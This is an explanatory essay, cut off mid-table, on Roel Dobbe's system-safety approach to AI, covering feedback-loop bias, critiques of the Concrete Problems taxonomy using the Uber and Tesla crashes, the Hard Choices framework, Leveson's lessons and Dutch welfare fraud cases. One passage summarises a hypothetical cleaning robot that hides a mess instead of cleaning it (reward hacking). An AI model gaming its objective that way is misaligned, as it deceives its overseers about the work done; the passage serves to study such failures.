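# Roel Dobbe on AI safety: system safety, sociotechnical hazards and the critique of existential-risk framing

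## From control engineering to the study of AI accidents, 2010–2020

Roel Dobbe is an assistant professor at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands who studies the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in public services, energy and healthcare. He trained as a control engineer, and he holds that safety is a property of a whole system of people, institutions and software, which nobody can judge from the AI model alone. His work draws on system safety, the engineering discipline of finding, eliminating and controlling hazards across a whole system and its life cycle. Engineers first developed it for aviation. Dobbe also publicly criticizes the attention that companies and governments give to the risk of human extinction from AI.

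Dobbe received his master's degree in systems and control from Delft in 2010. He worked as a management consultant before moving to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013 for a doctorate with the control theorist Claire Tomlin, which he finished in 2018, according to TU Delft. His thesis was on the data-driven monitoring and control of electric distribution networks, the local grids that bring power to homes, and the bibliography *Roel Dobbe* shows that most of his papers from those years were on similar subjects. From 2018 to 2020 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the AI Now Institute, a New York University centre that studies AI's social consequences. He then returned to Delft, where he now directs the Sociotechnical AI Systems Lab. A recent conference page, PublicSpaces' *Roel Dobbe*, calls him "Assistant Professor" in its heading and "Professor" in its text, but TU Delft's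 research portal lists him as an assistant professor, and his employer is the better authority.

In an interview with TU Delft, Dobbe described social security as critical infrastructure, like bridges and the power grid, because a mistake in an automated system can quickly harm a great many people. He concluded that society should not deploy such systems unless someone can prove they are consistently safe and just, a position he called controversial.

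### Feedback, hazards and two meanings of AI safety

Control engineers design ways to keep a process within bounds while conditions change. A controller measures the process, compares the measurement with a goal, acts, and measures again. This loop is called feedback, and a household thermostat is a familiar example. The controller bases its actions solely on its representation of the process, which engineers call a process model. If someone mounts a thermostat above a radiator, it will register a warm house and shut off the heating while the rest of the house is cold, even though no part of the thermostat is broken.

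In system safety, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to an accident or loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. A car moving at speed with nobody watching the road is in a hazardous state even if the road is empty. The definition matters because engineers can control the state of the car but usually not who steps into the road.

Dobbe applies these ideas to sociotechnical AI systems, meaning AI software together with the people who use it or are subject to it and the institutions that govern it. Safety is then an emergent property, which arises from the interaction of the parts and cannot be found in any one of them. "A knife cannot be safe, neither can an AI model," he wrote in the announcement for a University of Edinburgh talk, the *Governance Node Seminar*.

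People use the term "AI safety" for two concerns. One is preventing accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described an accident as a case where a designer had an objective or task in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The other is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The two concerns need not conflict. Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligent agents with the wrong goals often led to needless speculation, and they preferred problems that researchers could already experiment on. But they also expected those problems to become more important as AI grew more capable.

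### Bias as a feedback process

Dobbe's first substantial statement on AI and society was a position paper he wrote with three Berkeley colleagues for a workshop on fairness in machine learning. In *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018) objected that the field had concentrated on pre-existing bias, the kind a model inherits from its training data. They took two further kinds, technical bias and emergent bias, from the computer ethicists Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum.

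Technical bias arises when people turn human affairs into something a computer can process. It starts with measurement. When Netflix replaced its five-star scale with a simple "like", it changed how the system represented its viewers and what it recommended to them. Choosing variables and a type of model discards more information. Labels add another distortion, since police forces that want to predict crime usually have records of arrests rather than crimes. Finally, someone decides which errors to minimise. In forecasting whether a person will reoffend, a false positive can put someone who is no threat in prison, and a false negative can free someone who is dangerous. A model that predicts equally well for two groups may still spread these errors unequally between them. Dobbe and colleagues treated these steps as a matter of epistemology, the theory of knowledge, because each needs a justification,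 and often a value judgement, that the data cannot supply.

Emergent bias appears only when a system is in use, and the authors' account of it reflects their training in control theory. They described a decision-maker that acts on an environment, receives observations from it and updates its model. In predictive policing, the decision-maker is the police department and the environment is the city with its inhabitants. The department uses arrest records to make a forecast and sends out patrols based on it, and those patrols produce the next arrest records.

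In a hypothetical example, two districts, A and B, each have 100 offences a year, but past records show 60 in A and 40 in B. The police divide 100 patrols in proportion to last year's records. Each patrol finds one offence, so the new records again show 60 in A and 40 in B. A police chief who checks the forecast against the records will find it exactly right every year and will never learn that the districts have the same number of offences.

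This loop does not correct itself, and a small real difference can make matters worse. Under the rule just described, the ratio of A's records to B's is multiplied each year by the number of offences in A divided by the number in B. If the two areas have equal offences, the ratio stays the same. If B has 120 offences to A's 100, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.25 in the first year and to 1.04 in the second. After twenty years A receives about 4% of the patrols, although 45% of the offences happen there. The illustration leaves out calls from the public, which real departments also respond to. These calls weaken the loop because they do not depend entirely on where the patrols went. A survey of victims would also help, as would splitting a few patrols evenly regardless of the forecast.

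Control engineers call this difficulty closed-loop identification, which means estimating how a system behaves from data collected while a controller is already acting on it. Dobbe and colleagues recommended the literature on it but warned that social systems are harder to model than aircraft because they are slower and more open to outside influences such as the economy. They also concluded that fairness research needs causal or dynamic models to distinguish situations that deserve opposite verdicts but have identical statistics at a given moment.

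The paper ends with three principles: practitioners should keep an open record of biases and discuss it with domain experts, examine how their own background shapes the way they frame a problem, and work out with users and affected people which values a system should embody. This is sensible advice, but it does not follow up the paper's best idea, since it offers engineers no way to detect or break a feedback loop. The arithmetic shows that the mechanism is real, but the paper includes no experiment or estimate of how large such effects are, and it leaves open how much they matter in a given city. Later work studied these dynamics, including *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), which cites the 2018 paper.

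At AI Now, Dobbe began to study the AI industry as well as models in use. He co-wrote the institute's annual reports for 2018 and 2019, which called for accountability from the companies and public agencies that deploy AI. He and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the institute, also wrote "AI and Climate Change" (2019), about AI's energy use and the sale of AI tools to oil and gas companies. TU Delft says his research has informed policies including environmental assessments in the European Union's AI Act.

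### A taxonomy of accidents against real cases

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) is the work from Dobbe's AI Now years that bears most directly on AI safety. This short workshop paper, written in 2020 and posted online four years later, compares the best-known list of technical safety problems with actual failures. Its first author, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, is known for her work on auditing algorithms and was also at AI Now at the time.

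Amodei and colleagues sorted AI accidents by where in the technical design process the trouble starts, and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the designer gives the robot the wrong objective, it may knock over a vase because that is quicker (a negative side effect) or cover a mess so that it no longer sees one (reward hacking). If the objective is right but impractical to check often, the robot has to manage on limited feedback (scalable oversight). Learning can also lead to accidents. The robot may try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (a failure of safe exploration) or carry habits learned in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift). Raji and Dobbe examined safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight. For each, they looked for a real case that fitted the description and asked what the description missed.

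They chose two fatal crashes as examples for safe exploration. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test Volvo running experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the last seconds in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. With each switch it ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for a full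 second. Its designers intended this delay to guard against false alarms and let the human operator take over. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

Uber had made the important decisions well before that evening. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two operators to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. The self-driving unit had no safety division. NTSB investigators also found that earlier in the same trip, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, which put the car in a hazardous state then too, although nobody happened to be crossing.

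Raji and Dobbe overstated the investigators' finding when they wrote that the official cause was Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed these three to the company's safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's impairment by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of road tests. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, came closer to Raji and Dobbe's reading. He called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reported.

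The second crash happened on 7 May 2016 near Williston, Florida, when a Tesla Model S under the control of Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran at 74 miles an hour into the trailer of a truck turning across its path, killing the car's driver. Neither the forward collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Raji and Dobbe used the case to argue against safe interruptibility, a favourite technical remedy that ensures a human can always stop the machine, since this driver could have stopped the car and did not. They describe him as "bewildered and terrified", but the NTSB attributed his lack of reaction to inattention caused by overreliance on automation, which Autopilot's design had permitted. They also leave out the first half of the NTSB's probable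 cause, the truck driver's failure to yield.

The corrected version still supports Raji and Dobbe's main point, since an override does little good if the design lets the person responsible for using it stop paying attention. Their claim that the trouble lay in people's engagement with the safety features "rather than the technical function" of those features is harder to defend. In the Uber case, the NTSB faulted the braking logic and the removal of the Volvo's own systems as well as the supervision. When a British test centre recreated the crash with a standard Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed markedly before hitting it. The investigators also calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Either a technical or an organisational change might have saved the woman's life, which is a better argument for looking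 at the whole system than the one Raji and Dobbe made.

The two car cases may also not fit the category of safe exploration, which for Amodei and colleagues concerns a learning agent that takes an exploratory action it cannot undo. Neither car was trying anything out, although the companies were experimenting by collecting data with unfinished systems on public roads. Raji and Dobbe in effect applied the word "exploration" to the firm instead of the algorithm. That seems useful, though it changes what the original category is about.

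Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects was the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix released viewers' rating records to the contestants, other researchers showed how to break the anonymity of the data, and subscribers sued. Raji and Dobbe argued that "side effect" is the wrong term when a company gains from what harms others. Whoever controls the system decides whose interests count, and Netflix's subscribers had some leverage only because US law protects video records unusually well. They also described harms that arise from building models: poorly paid workers label disturbing material, companies gather face images without regard for privacy, and computing uses energy, the subject of Dobbe's work with Whittaker.

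A defender of the taxonomy could reply that the Netflix case lies outside its categories and so does not refute them. Amodei and colleagues limited themselves to unintended harm and expressly left privacy, fairness and economic effects to other work as important matters. They even described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding externalities, the costs that fall on people outside a transaction. Raji and Dobbe dispute where the boundary was drawn. A field called AI safety that considers only harms a well-meaning designer did not want will have nothing to offer people whom a designer knowingly harms.

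Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is a cancer treatment tool based on IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent 62 million dollars over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the tool drew on official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help in the clinic. Raji and Dobbe also describe a drug for tumours with a particular genetic mutation, which regulators approved in 2018 on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. They write that the programme shut down "as a result", but the article they cite for the shutdown dates from 2017, before the drug was approved. The drug therefore illustrates a weakness of the method but cannot explain the end of the project. No physician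 trusted the tool enough to use it on actual patients, so the case is an expensive failure and not an accident. It could also serve as an example of distributional shift, one of the two categories Raji and Dobbe left out.

Raji and Dobbe drew three conclusions from these cases. Safety researchers should study mistakes in engineering practice, such as integration and maintenance, and not only flaws in theoretical design. They should validate their research problems inductively, starting from real cases. They should also judge accidents by their effect on everyone concerned, not only by whether the system did what its designer intended, and give affected communities a real chance to dissent.

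The four cases Raji and Dobbe chose give some support to the first and third of these claims. The Uber investigation is enough to show that a list sorted by stages of technical design can miss causes that mattered. Four cases cannot show how often this happens, yet Raji and Dobbe close by claiming that reports "hardly ever" attribute many of these failures to a technological malfunction. Their selection left out reward hacking and distributional shift, where the fault is most likely to be in the software. Accident investigators also routinely look for organisational causes, so they will tend to find some. A list of research problems can also be useful without a full account of causes. Amodei and colleagues wanted to know what machine learning researchers should work on, and it would still be useful to build a car that keeps track of a pedestrian when it reclassifies her.

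Raji and Dobbe do least to follow the second of their conclusions. An inductive test would select incidents from a register by a rule fixed beforehand, have several people sort them independently, and count how many do not fit the taxonomy. They called their paper an initial investigation, and it falls well short of such a test.

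## Who defines safety and how it is enforced: the theory of 2021 and 2022

Raji and Dobbe wanted researchers to judge an accident by its effect on everyone concerned. But they may disagree about what counts as harm, and even when they agree, someone has to keep the system from causing it. Dobbe addressed the disagreement in a paper with Yonatan Mintz of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a co-author of the 2018 study of bias. He addressed enforcement in a handbook chapter he wrote alone.

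### Hard choices

The workshop version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020), written in 2019, starts from a dispute over face recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to compare members of Congress with publicly available arrest photographs. The service wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the score above which the software reports a match, lower than the company recommended for such a risky task. Dobbe and colleagues remarked that some of Amazon's own thresholds appeared arbitrary. They also thought the two sides meant different things by protection. Amazon judged the service by its agreements with customers, while the ACLU judged it by what it could do to people the police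 might look for.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021), the longer journal version, calls this kind of disagreement normative indeterminacy. People have not settled on a standard of good behaviour, so any specification of the system is incomplete. Under normative uncertainty, by contrast, a standard exists and the machine has yet to learn it. More data can reduce uncertainty but cannot remove indeterminacy. Repeating the ACLU's test a thousand times would have given a precise error rate, but people would still have had to decide who may set the threshold.

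Their account of such decisions comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A hard choice, in Chang's sense, is between options that are on a par, meaning that they matter to a similar degree but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they are not equal. For example, a hospital may have to choose between an accurate model nobody can explain and a somewhat less accurate one that doctors can check. If the two were equal in value, one more percentage point of accuracy would tip the balance, but for many people it would not. The options are still comparable, because a very large gap in accuracy would decide the matter. Chang holds that a person can resolve such a choice by committing to one option, which creates a reason for it.

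Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that Chang developed the idea of commitment for an individual. They conclude that a hard choice among several parties is political, because the parties differ in interests and power. This is a bigger step than they suggest, because a hospital's doctors, patients and insurers have no single will to commit. An individual's commitment gives that individual a reason, but it is unclear what reason an outvoted patient gains when a majority or a company commits.

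They also sorted existing work on AI by three philosophical views of vagueness, which they illustrated with an old puzzle about when a heap of sand stops being a heap if it loses one grain at a time. Epistemicists think there is an exact number of grains, but we don't know it. Dobbe and colleagues saw the same attitude in research that treats human values as something hidden that a machine can learn from behaviour. Their main example was Stuart Russell, founder of the Berkeley centre that funded Gilbert. Russell proposes machines that satisfy human preferences as fully as possible but start out unsure what those preferences are. Dobbe and colleagues objected that behaviour may offer too little to learn from, and that watching people closely enough to learn their values may amount to surveillance.

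An ontic incomparabilist thinks nothing in the world could settle where the heap ends. The paper links this view to value pluralism and to critics who refuse harmful systems, including one who compared face recognition to plutonium. Refusal can stop a system but does not show what a fairer arrangement would look like. A semantic indeterminist thinks a heap is whatever a community of speakers agrees to call one. The counterpart in AI is fairness research, which has produced many definitions of bias and leaves designers or users to choose among them.

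This is a helpful guide to what each group pays attention to, whether preferences, refusals or outcomes across social groups. Its philosophical basis is less secure. An engineer may learn preferences from data because the method works well enough, without believing that all values fit on one scale. Dobbe and colleagues also call vagueness the ultimate source of hard cases, whereas Chang offered parity as an alternative to that explanation.

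### Design stages, dissent and deadlock

The framework places hard choices at particular points in a system's development. Work begins with a sociotechnical specification, which settles what the system is for, who will run it and who has a say. Involving more people makes the result more legitimate, but it also makes it harder to agree on requirements that anyone can build. Three design stages follow, and developers return to them as new disputes come up.

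Featurization determines what the model can represent. If a benefits office leaves illness out of its data, the model cannot take it into account and would be underfeaturized, in the paper's terms. If the office includes nationality, the model may treat people as suspect because of it, without anyone being able to contest this, which would make the model misfeaturized. Optimization sets the criteria for good performance and tests the system against them through verification and validation. (The paper's short definitions of these two terms reverse their usual engineering meanings. Verification normally means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it meets its users' needs.) Integration concerns what people can do once the system is in use. They can leave, or stay and press for changes, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice.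 People who live on benefits can hardly leave, so voice is especially important in public services.

Throughout, developers make commitments, which are pledges to stakeholders about how the system will operate, and stakeholders answer with dissent. The authors followed the political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in treating dissent as important, but defined it as a control engineer might, as purposeful feedback that lies outside earlier inputs and challenges the grounds for agreement on the specification. A user who files an error report points out that an output was wrong by the system's own standard, whereas a dissenter objects to the standard itself. Ordinary quality control misses such objections when its only channels are for error reports.

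The paper gives much less detail on what happens when dissenters do not give way. Dobbe and colleagues write that the parties must settle in advance any disagreement that would prevent the system from operating successfully, and defer the rest so that stakeholders can judge it in light of their own involvement and concerns. The paper adds that if dissent persists, the option of not designing the system should remain open.

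Read strictly, the second rule is a veto, which favours people who prefer the status quo. A benefits office that can't use a fraud model goes back to finding fraud through tips, hunches or random checks, which also harm people. Read loosely, the rule only means that developers may stop, as they already could, and they decide whether the dissent has lasted long enough. The authors propose no voting rule, deadline or appeals body.

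They had come closer to an answer in the Rekognition case, where they wrote that either one definition of protection must take absolute priority or the parties must submit to a consistent external standard. Such a standard needs a legislature, a regulator or a court behind it. The journal version likewise ends with a call for democratic oversight with "teeth". But if public bodies break the deadlock, it is hard to see why deliberation should be what the authors call "the goal of AI Safety". People could deliberate very well and still end up with a system that hurts someone.

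### Leveson's seven lessons

For enforcement, Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers in aerospace and defence have practised system safety for some 70 years, according to Leveson's *Safety III* (2020). In a later paper, *Safety-III* (2026), she calls the fall in accidents in industries such as aviation "spectacular". Aircraft, training and navigation improved over the same decades, so the accident record cannot show how much system safety contributed.

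Dobbe took seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) and drew a consequence for AI from each.

| | Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's implication for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. | Find and eliminate hazards in the whole system, beyond the model. |
| 2 | Accidents involve the entire sociotechnical system, and a chain of events cannot describe them adequately. | Put constraints on people, software and institutions, and make someone responsible for enforcing each. |
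| 3 | Probabilistic risk analysis may not be the best way to understand safety. | Write down the goals, actions, observations and process model on which safe control depends. |
| 4 | Operator error is a product of the operator's environment. | Bring the mental models of designers, operators and affected people into line. |
| 5 | Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe. | Include software and the organisations that supply it in hazard analysis. |
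| 6 | Systems tend to drift towards higher risk, in ways that engineers can predict and detect. | Keep checking through audits, investigations and reporting systems. |
| 7 | Blame is the enemy of safety. | Build an organisation that learns from what goes wrong. |

The first lesson depends on the distinction between reliability and safety, which everyday language blurs. Reliability is the probability that a component will meet its specification over time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure the reliability of a single valve, but its safety depends on its surroundings. The Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft, was lost in 1999 after its software mistook noise from sensors in the landing legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines during the descent. The software met its specification, which did not require it to ignore those sensors at height, so reliability is not sufficient for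 safety. It is also not necessary, because a fraud model that is often wrong does little damage if its warnings lead only to a friendly phone call.

Leveson supports this with a study of 387 software errors in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came mostly from faulty requirements and misunderstandings about the software's connections to the rest of the craft. Two spacecraft are a small sample, and programmers wrote that code line by line. Nobody writes a complete specification of a face or a fraudster for a model that learns from data, so flawed requirements are hard to distinguish from flawed implementations. This makes Leveson's warning about requirements more pressing for AI. It also weakens the claim that removing errors has little effect on safety, because in some uses misclassification is the hazard and a better classifier would help.

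System safety imposes safety constraints, which are limits on behaviour that keep a system out of hazardous states. In one of Leveson's examples, the temperature of a chemical reactor must stay below a particular level. The designers decide to cool it with a condenser, so the software must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open. A safety control structure then assigns responsibility for each constraint. For drinking water in Ontario, local utilities add chlorine and measure how much remains, which gives quick feedback, and they test water samples, which is slower but provides more information. The province must ensure that the regulators do their job.

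Dobbe prefers constraints to probabilities because a model trained to reduce the probability of error may still produce a dangerous output. But constraints often need numbers too. Engineers can use chemistry to set a reactor's maximum temperature, but a benefits office has no comparable way to determine how many innocent people it may investigate.

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 households commit fraud. At one threshold, a model flags 900 of them and 5% of the honest households, or 4,950 false alarms. At a stricter threshold, it flags 600 fraudulent households and 1% of the honest ones, or 990. The stricter threshold wrongly flags 3,960 fewer honest households but misses 300 more cases of fraud. No statistic can determine whether that is a good exchange, and this is the kind of question "Hard Choices" is about. The answer also depends on what happens after a household is flagged. In his December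 2022 summary of the chapter for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Dobbe gives a useful rule, which is to assume that the system will fail and show that you know how to prevent harm when it does. For example, an office can forbid any demand for money until a person has examined the evidence, whichever threshold it uses.

### The conditions of control and two Dutch cases

To keep a process safe, a controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe its state and, like the thermostat, a process model. Leveson illustrates a failure of observation with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. The captain could not see the bow doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them. He assumed they were shut and left the mooring.

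When the process model does not match the process, a controller can go wrong in four ways. It may take an unsafe action, omit a necessary one, act too early or too late, or stop an action too soon or continue it too long.

Dobbe applied these ideas to the Dutch government's search for welfare fraud, discussing together two cases that are better treated separately. One is SyRI (System Risk Indication), a legal instrument that used statistical risk profiles to detect fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague found SyRI and its legislation unlawful because they violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In the passage Dobbe quotes, the court objected that the legislation did not specify which objective facts could justify concluding that someone posed an increased risk.

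The other case is the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into heavy debt and had to sell their homes or cars, and Dobbe also reports divorces and suicides. Later in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that officials had used a risk classification system other than SyRI.

Dobbe found "the sheer lack of a process model" in the childcare case, with no account of what a false accusation does to a household. The goal included no safeguard against accusing innocent people. Observation failed because the inputs were illegitimate. The algorithms also discriminated by ethnicity and income. Only the condition of action was met, since officials had ample power over the families, and this made the other failures dangerous.

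The four kinds of error also fit a case like this one. The office takes an unsafe action when it demands money from a family that owes none, and it omits a necessary action when it offers no real appeal. An appeal that succeeds after the family has sold its house comes too late. If the office keeps collecting after the family has proved its case, it carries on too long.

Dobbe argued that a process model covering the families' finances and health would have led designers to constraints that rule out unjustified accusations, including proper legal protection and due process. Lawyers would have asked for due process without any control theory, but the method could still help by making designers ask about such protections before the system goes into use. It is doubtful that this would have changed anything here, since Dobbe himself writes that the system belonged to a broader policy that dehumanised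 thousands of families. Officials may welcome a better process model if they lack information about harm, but they have little use for one if they regard harshness as the policy.

SyRI fits the scheme in a different way. The court could object without waiting for an accident. Its objection concerned observation one level higher, where citizens and judges could not see which facts a risk flag was based on and so could not check how the government used it.

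### Complexity, drift and blame

Leveson calls one source of trouble the curse of flexibility. Physical materials limit how complicated a mechanical autopilot can become, but software has no such limit, so engineers can build programs whose behaviour they cannot predict, until nobody knows what the software should or should not do. Dobbe narrows Leveson's point by tracing the most serious software problems to outsourcing. In Leveson's book, these problems start wherever an expert on autopilots has to explain the job to a programmer, which can happen inside one company. Dobbe's own example, cloud computing, extends the point better. A public body that rents a bundle of AI tools from a large vendor may be unable to build its safety requirements into them from end to end. Dobbe also called large language models "unsafe by design" and later said the same of general-purpose AI.

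The method is also harder to apply to open-ended software. Hazard analysis needs a system boundary, and Dobbe would include within it the conditions for an accident that designers can influence. Drawing that boundary is feasible for a benefits model that one office uses for one purpose, but much harder for a language model that millions of people use for their own purposes. Marais, Dulac and Leveson (2004) offer a partial answer in *Beyond Normal Accidents*: analysts usually cannot predict every accident scenario, but they can prevent whole classes of accident and limit the damage without knowing every cause. A shipbuilder can install lifeboats without foreseeing every way a ship might sink, but does know that sinking is the loss to prepare for. The developer of a general-purpose model has no similarly short list of losses.

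Even a well-designed system can become more dangerous over time. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen found that organisations under pressure to cut costs weaken their defences through many decisions that each seem sensible to the person making them. At the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed at least 2,000 people in 1984, the refrigeration, flare tower, scrubber and alarms were all out of operation at once, which the plant's history in the preceding years helps explain. Uber's decision to cut its test crews from two operators to one may be a smaller example.

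Dobbe recommended audits, investigations and reporting systems to detect such drift. He warned that people may behave differently when they expect an audit and may keep quiet if they fear someone will use a report against them. Leveson also asks for leading indicators, early measurements that show risk rising, but Dobbe's chapter proposes none for AI. A benefits office could count how often caseworkers overrule the model, though a falling number might mean that the model had improved or that caseworkers had stopped checking it.

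Safety researchers disagree about how far to rely on such people. According to the blog post *Safe by design?* (2020), Leveson thinks that engineers who depend on human adaptation have failed to control the hazards, while the rival school of resilience engineering thinks such dependence is inevitable in messy systems. This somewhat overstates the contrast, because Leveson writes in her book that human operators are so valuable because they can adapt, and she asks designers to make errors visible and reversible before they do harm.

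The seventh lesson takes up Leveson's complaint that blame leads investigators to stop looking once they have found a culprit. Dobbe still wants people to be held responsible, and he adopted the idea of a Just Culture from Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot. In a Just Culture, an organisation handles mishaps through a procedure separate from performance reviews, explains how it reaches its judgements and allows appeals. It also decides who takes part and who chooses them, so that managers cannot impose the outcome. Staff can then report problems without fear but still have to answer for what they do.

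This works best when the people who report and the people at risk belong to the same organisation, or at least share the same danger, as pilots and passengers do. The families in the childcare scandal were outsiders. A procedure that makes officials feel safe enough to speak may prevent the next scandal, but it does not compensate those families or establish that someone wronged them. Aviation's reputation for a good safety culture did not protect Boeing's passengers either. Dobbe's summary cites a US House of Representatives inquiry that found commercial pressure, a culture of concealment and undue influence over the company's oversight when it investigated the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

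Dobbe wrote that it would be naive to expect these strategies to transfer easily to AI, because its flexibility makes process models and control structures hard to formulate. He suggested that the strategies might be most useful for deciding whether to use AI at all. He also warned that system safety methods always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", and asked that vulnerable people have a say. Leveson's recent definition of safety, freedom from unacceptable losses "as identified by the system stakeholders", raises the same issue, because stakeholders may not agree on which losses are unacceptable.

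In the University of Edinburgh seminar announcement, Dobbe wrote that he had become convinced that people should map the relationships in a sociotechnical system before they deliberate about its ethics. A map would give the parties a common picture to argue over. But an analyst needs a list of losses to start the map, and the parties already disagree about what belongs on that list.

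## Studies in public services and other organisations, 2022–2026

Dobbe based his 2022 chapter on published accounts of accidents. He and his colleagues have since interviewed people who build, use and supervise machine learning systems, and tried one of Leveson's methods on systems still in development. Much of this work comes from his Sociotechnical AI Systems Lab. Íñigo de Troya, who did a doctorate there under Dobbe, Neelke Doorn and Virginia Dignum, has studied risk prediction in public employment services and the registers in which cities list their algorithms, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Íñigo de Troya*.

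### What officials noticed and what they left out

Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, including Dobbe, interviewed twelve professionals from ten Dutch government organisations for *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (2024). Six worked for bodies that used machine learning and six for agencies that supervised its use. The researchers asked broad questions about risks and ways to reduce them, then sorted the answers using concepts from system safety.

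The interviewees' worries fell into five groups. One was organisational complexity. An interviewee described a citizen who kept suffering wrong decisions until everyone involved met and found that the agency receiving the data read it differently from the agency that had issued it. Another was a weak safety culture, in which staff filled in checklists instead of thinking about danger and agencies kept quiet about mistakes for fear of the political reaction. A third was a lack of knowledge, for example among civil servants who had to check a model's output without training. A fourth was poor data and algorithms, and one interviewee knew of a model that an organisation used despite its very low accuracy. The fifth was the complexity of the systems themselves, as when one model's mistaken output becomes another's input.

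The citizen in that story was in something like a digital cage, a term for information systems that hold people to whatever is in the government's records about them. The fault lay between the two agencies, so a better model at either one would not have helped. *Dismantling Digital Cages* (2022), which Sem Nouws worked on with Dobbe, studies how public bodies design algorithmic systems. Their 2024 chapter, *The Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration*, proposes a way to analyse how AI contributes to the arbitrary exercise of power and so harms citizens, according to TU Delft's *R.I.J. Dobbe*.

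Delfos and colleagues also found four parts of system safety that no interviewee had brought up. Interviewees feared accidents such as discriminatory decisions and privacy breaches, but did not mention setting explicit safety goals or constraints, such as one that keeps a train from moving with a door open. They knew that social factors mattered but tended to treat bias as a fault to fix inside the model, although it often starts with how people record data. They talked about responsibilities but did not describe a control structure running from legislators down to operators. They also did not mention that systems drift towards higher risk. In TU Delft's *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer*, the researchers advised officials to decide which accidents they want to prevent before designing a system, and to keep considering safety in later evaluations.

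It is hard to see what answer would have counted against the theory, because Delfos and colleagues took remarks that matched system safety as support and took silence about a concept as a gap in the interviewees' thinking. An official who says nothing about drift may never have thought of it, or may have had more pressing worries. Delfos and colleagues accept that officials in other countries might answer differently and that their method cannot show that systems theory is the best framework. The finding about missing safety goals and constraints still seems useful, and it would be easy to check by asking the same ten organisations for their written safety requirements.

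### Vulnerabilities at two banks

In *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) did similar research at two Dutch banks. Bank A used machine learning to sort alerts about possible money laundering and to find suspicious behaviour that its fixed rules missed. Bank B used it to choose which customers to email about investing. Dobbe and Wolters interviewed 18 people. Eleven worked at the banks or at the outside firm that built Bank B's model, and seven represented civil society organisations and regulators.

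Before these interviews, they searched the literature for vulnerabilities, meaning shortcomings in a model or its surroundings that can turn into hazards. They found 24 and grouped them into eight dimensions.

| Dimension | What can go wrong | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | The organisation builds a model without working out what the process around it needs. | Bank A's data scientists described the model's inputs in terms its crime analysts could not understand. |
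| Bias and error | The output is wrong, or wrong more often for some groups. | Bank A's analysts received alerts that contained no transactions. |
| Interpretation | People misread the output or rely on it too much. | Bank B's analyst had to check a list that showed only customer ID numbers. |
| Performative behaviour | People change their behaviour because of the model. | A regulator warned that money launderers could evade a model once they knew how it worked. |
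| Adaptation | Users work around the system or put it to new uses. | Bank A put some models into production that staff hardly used. |
| Dynamic change | The world changes and the model no longer fits it. | The stock market fall of March 2020 made Bank B's predictions unusable. |
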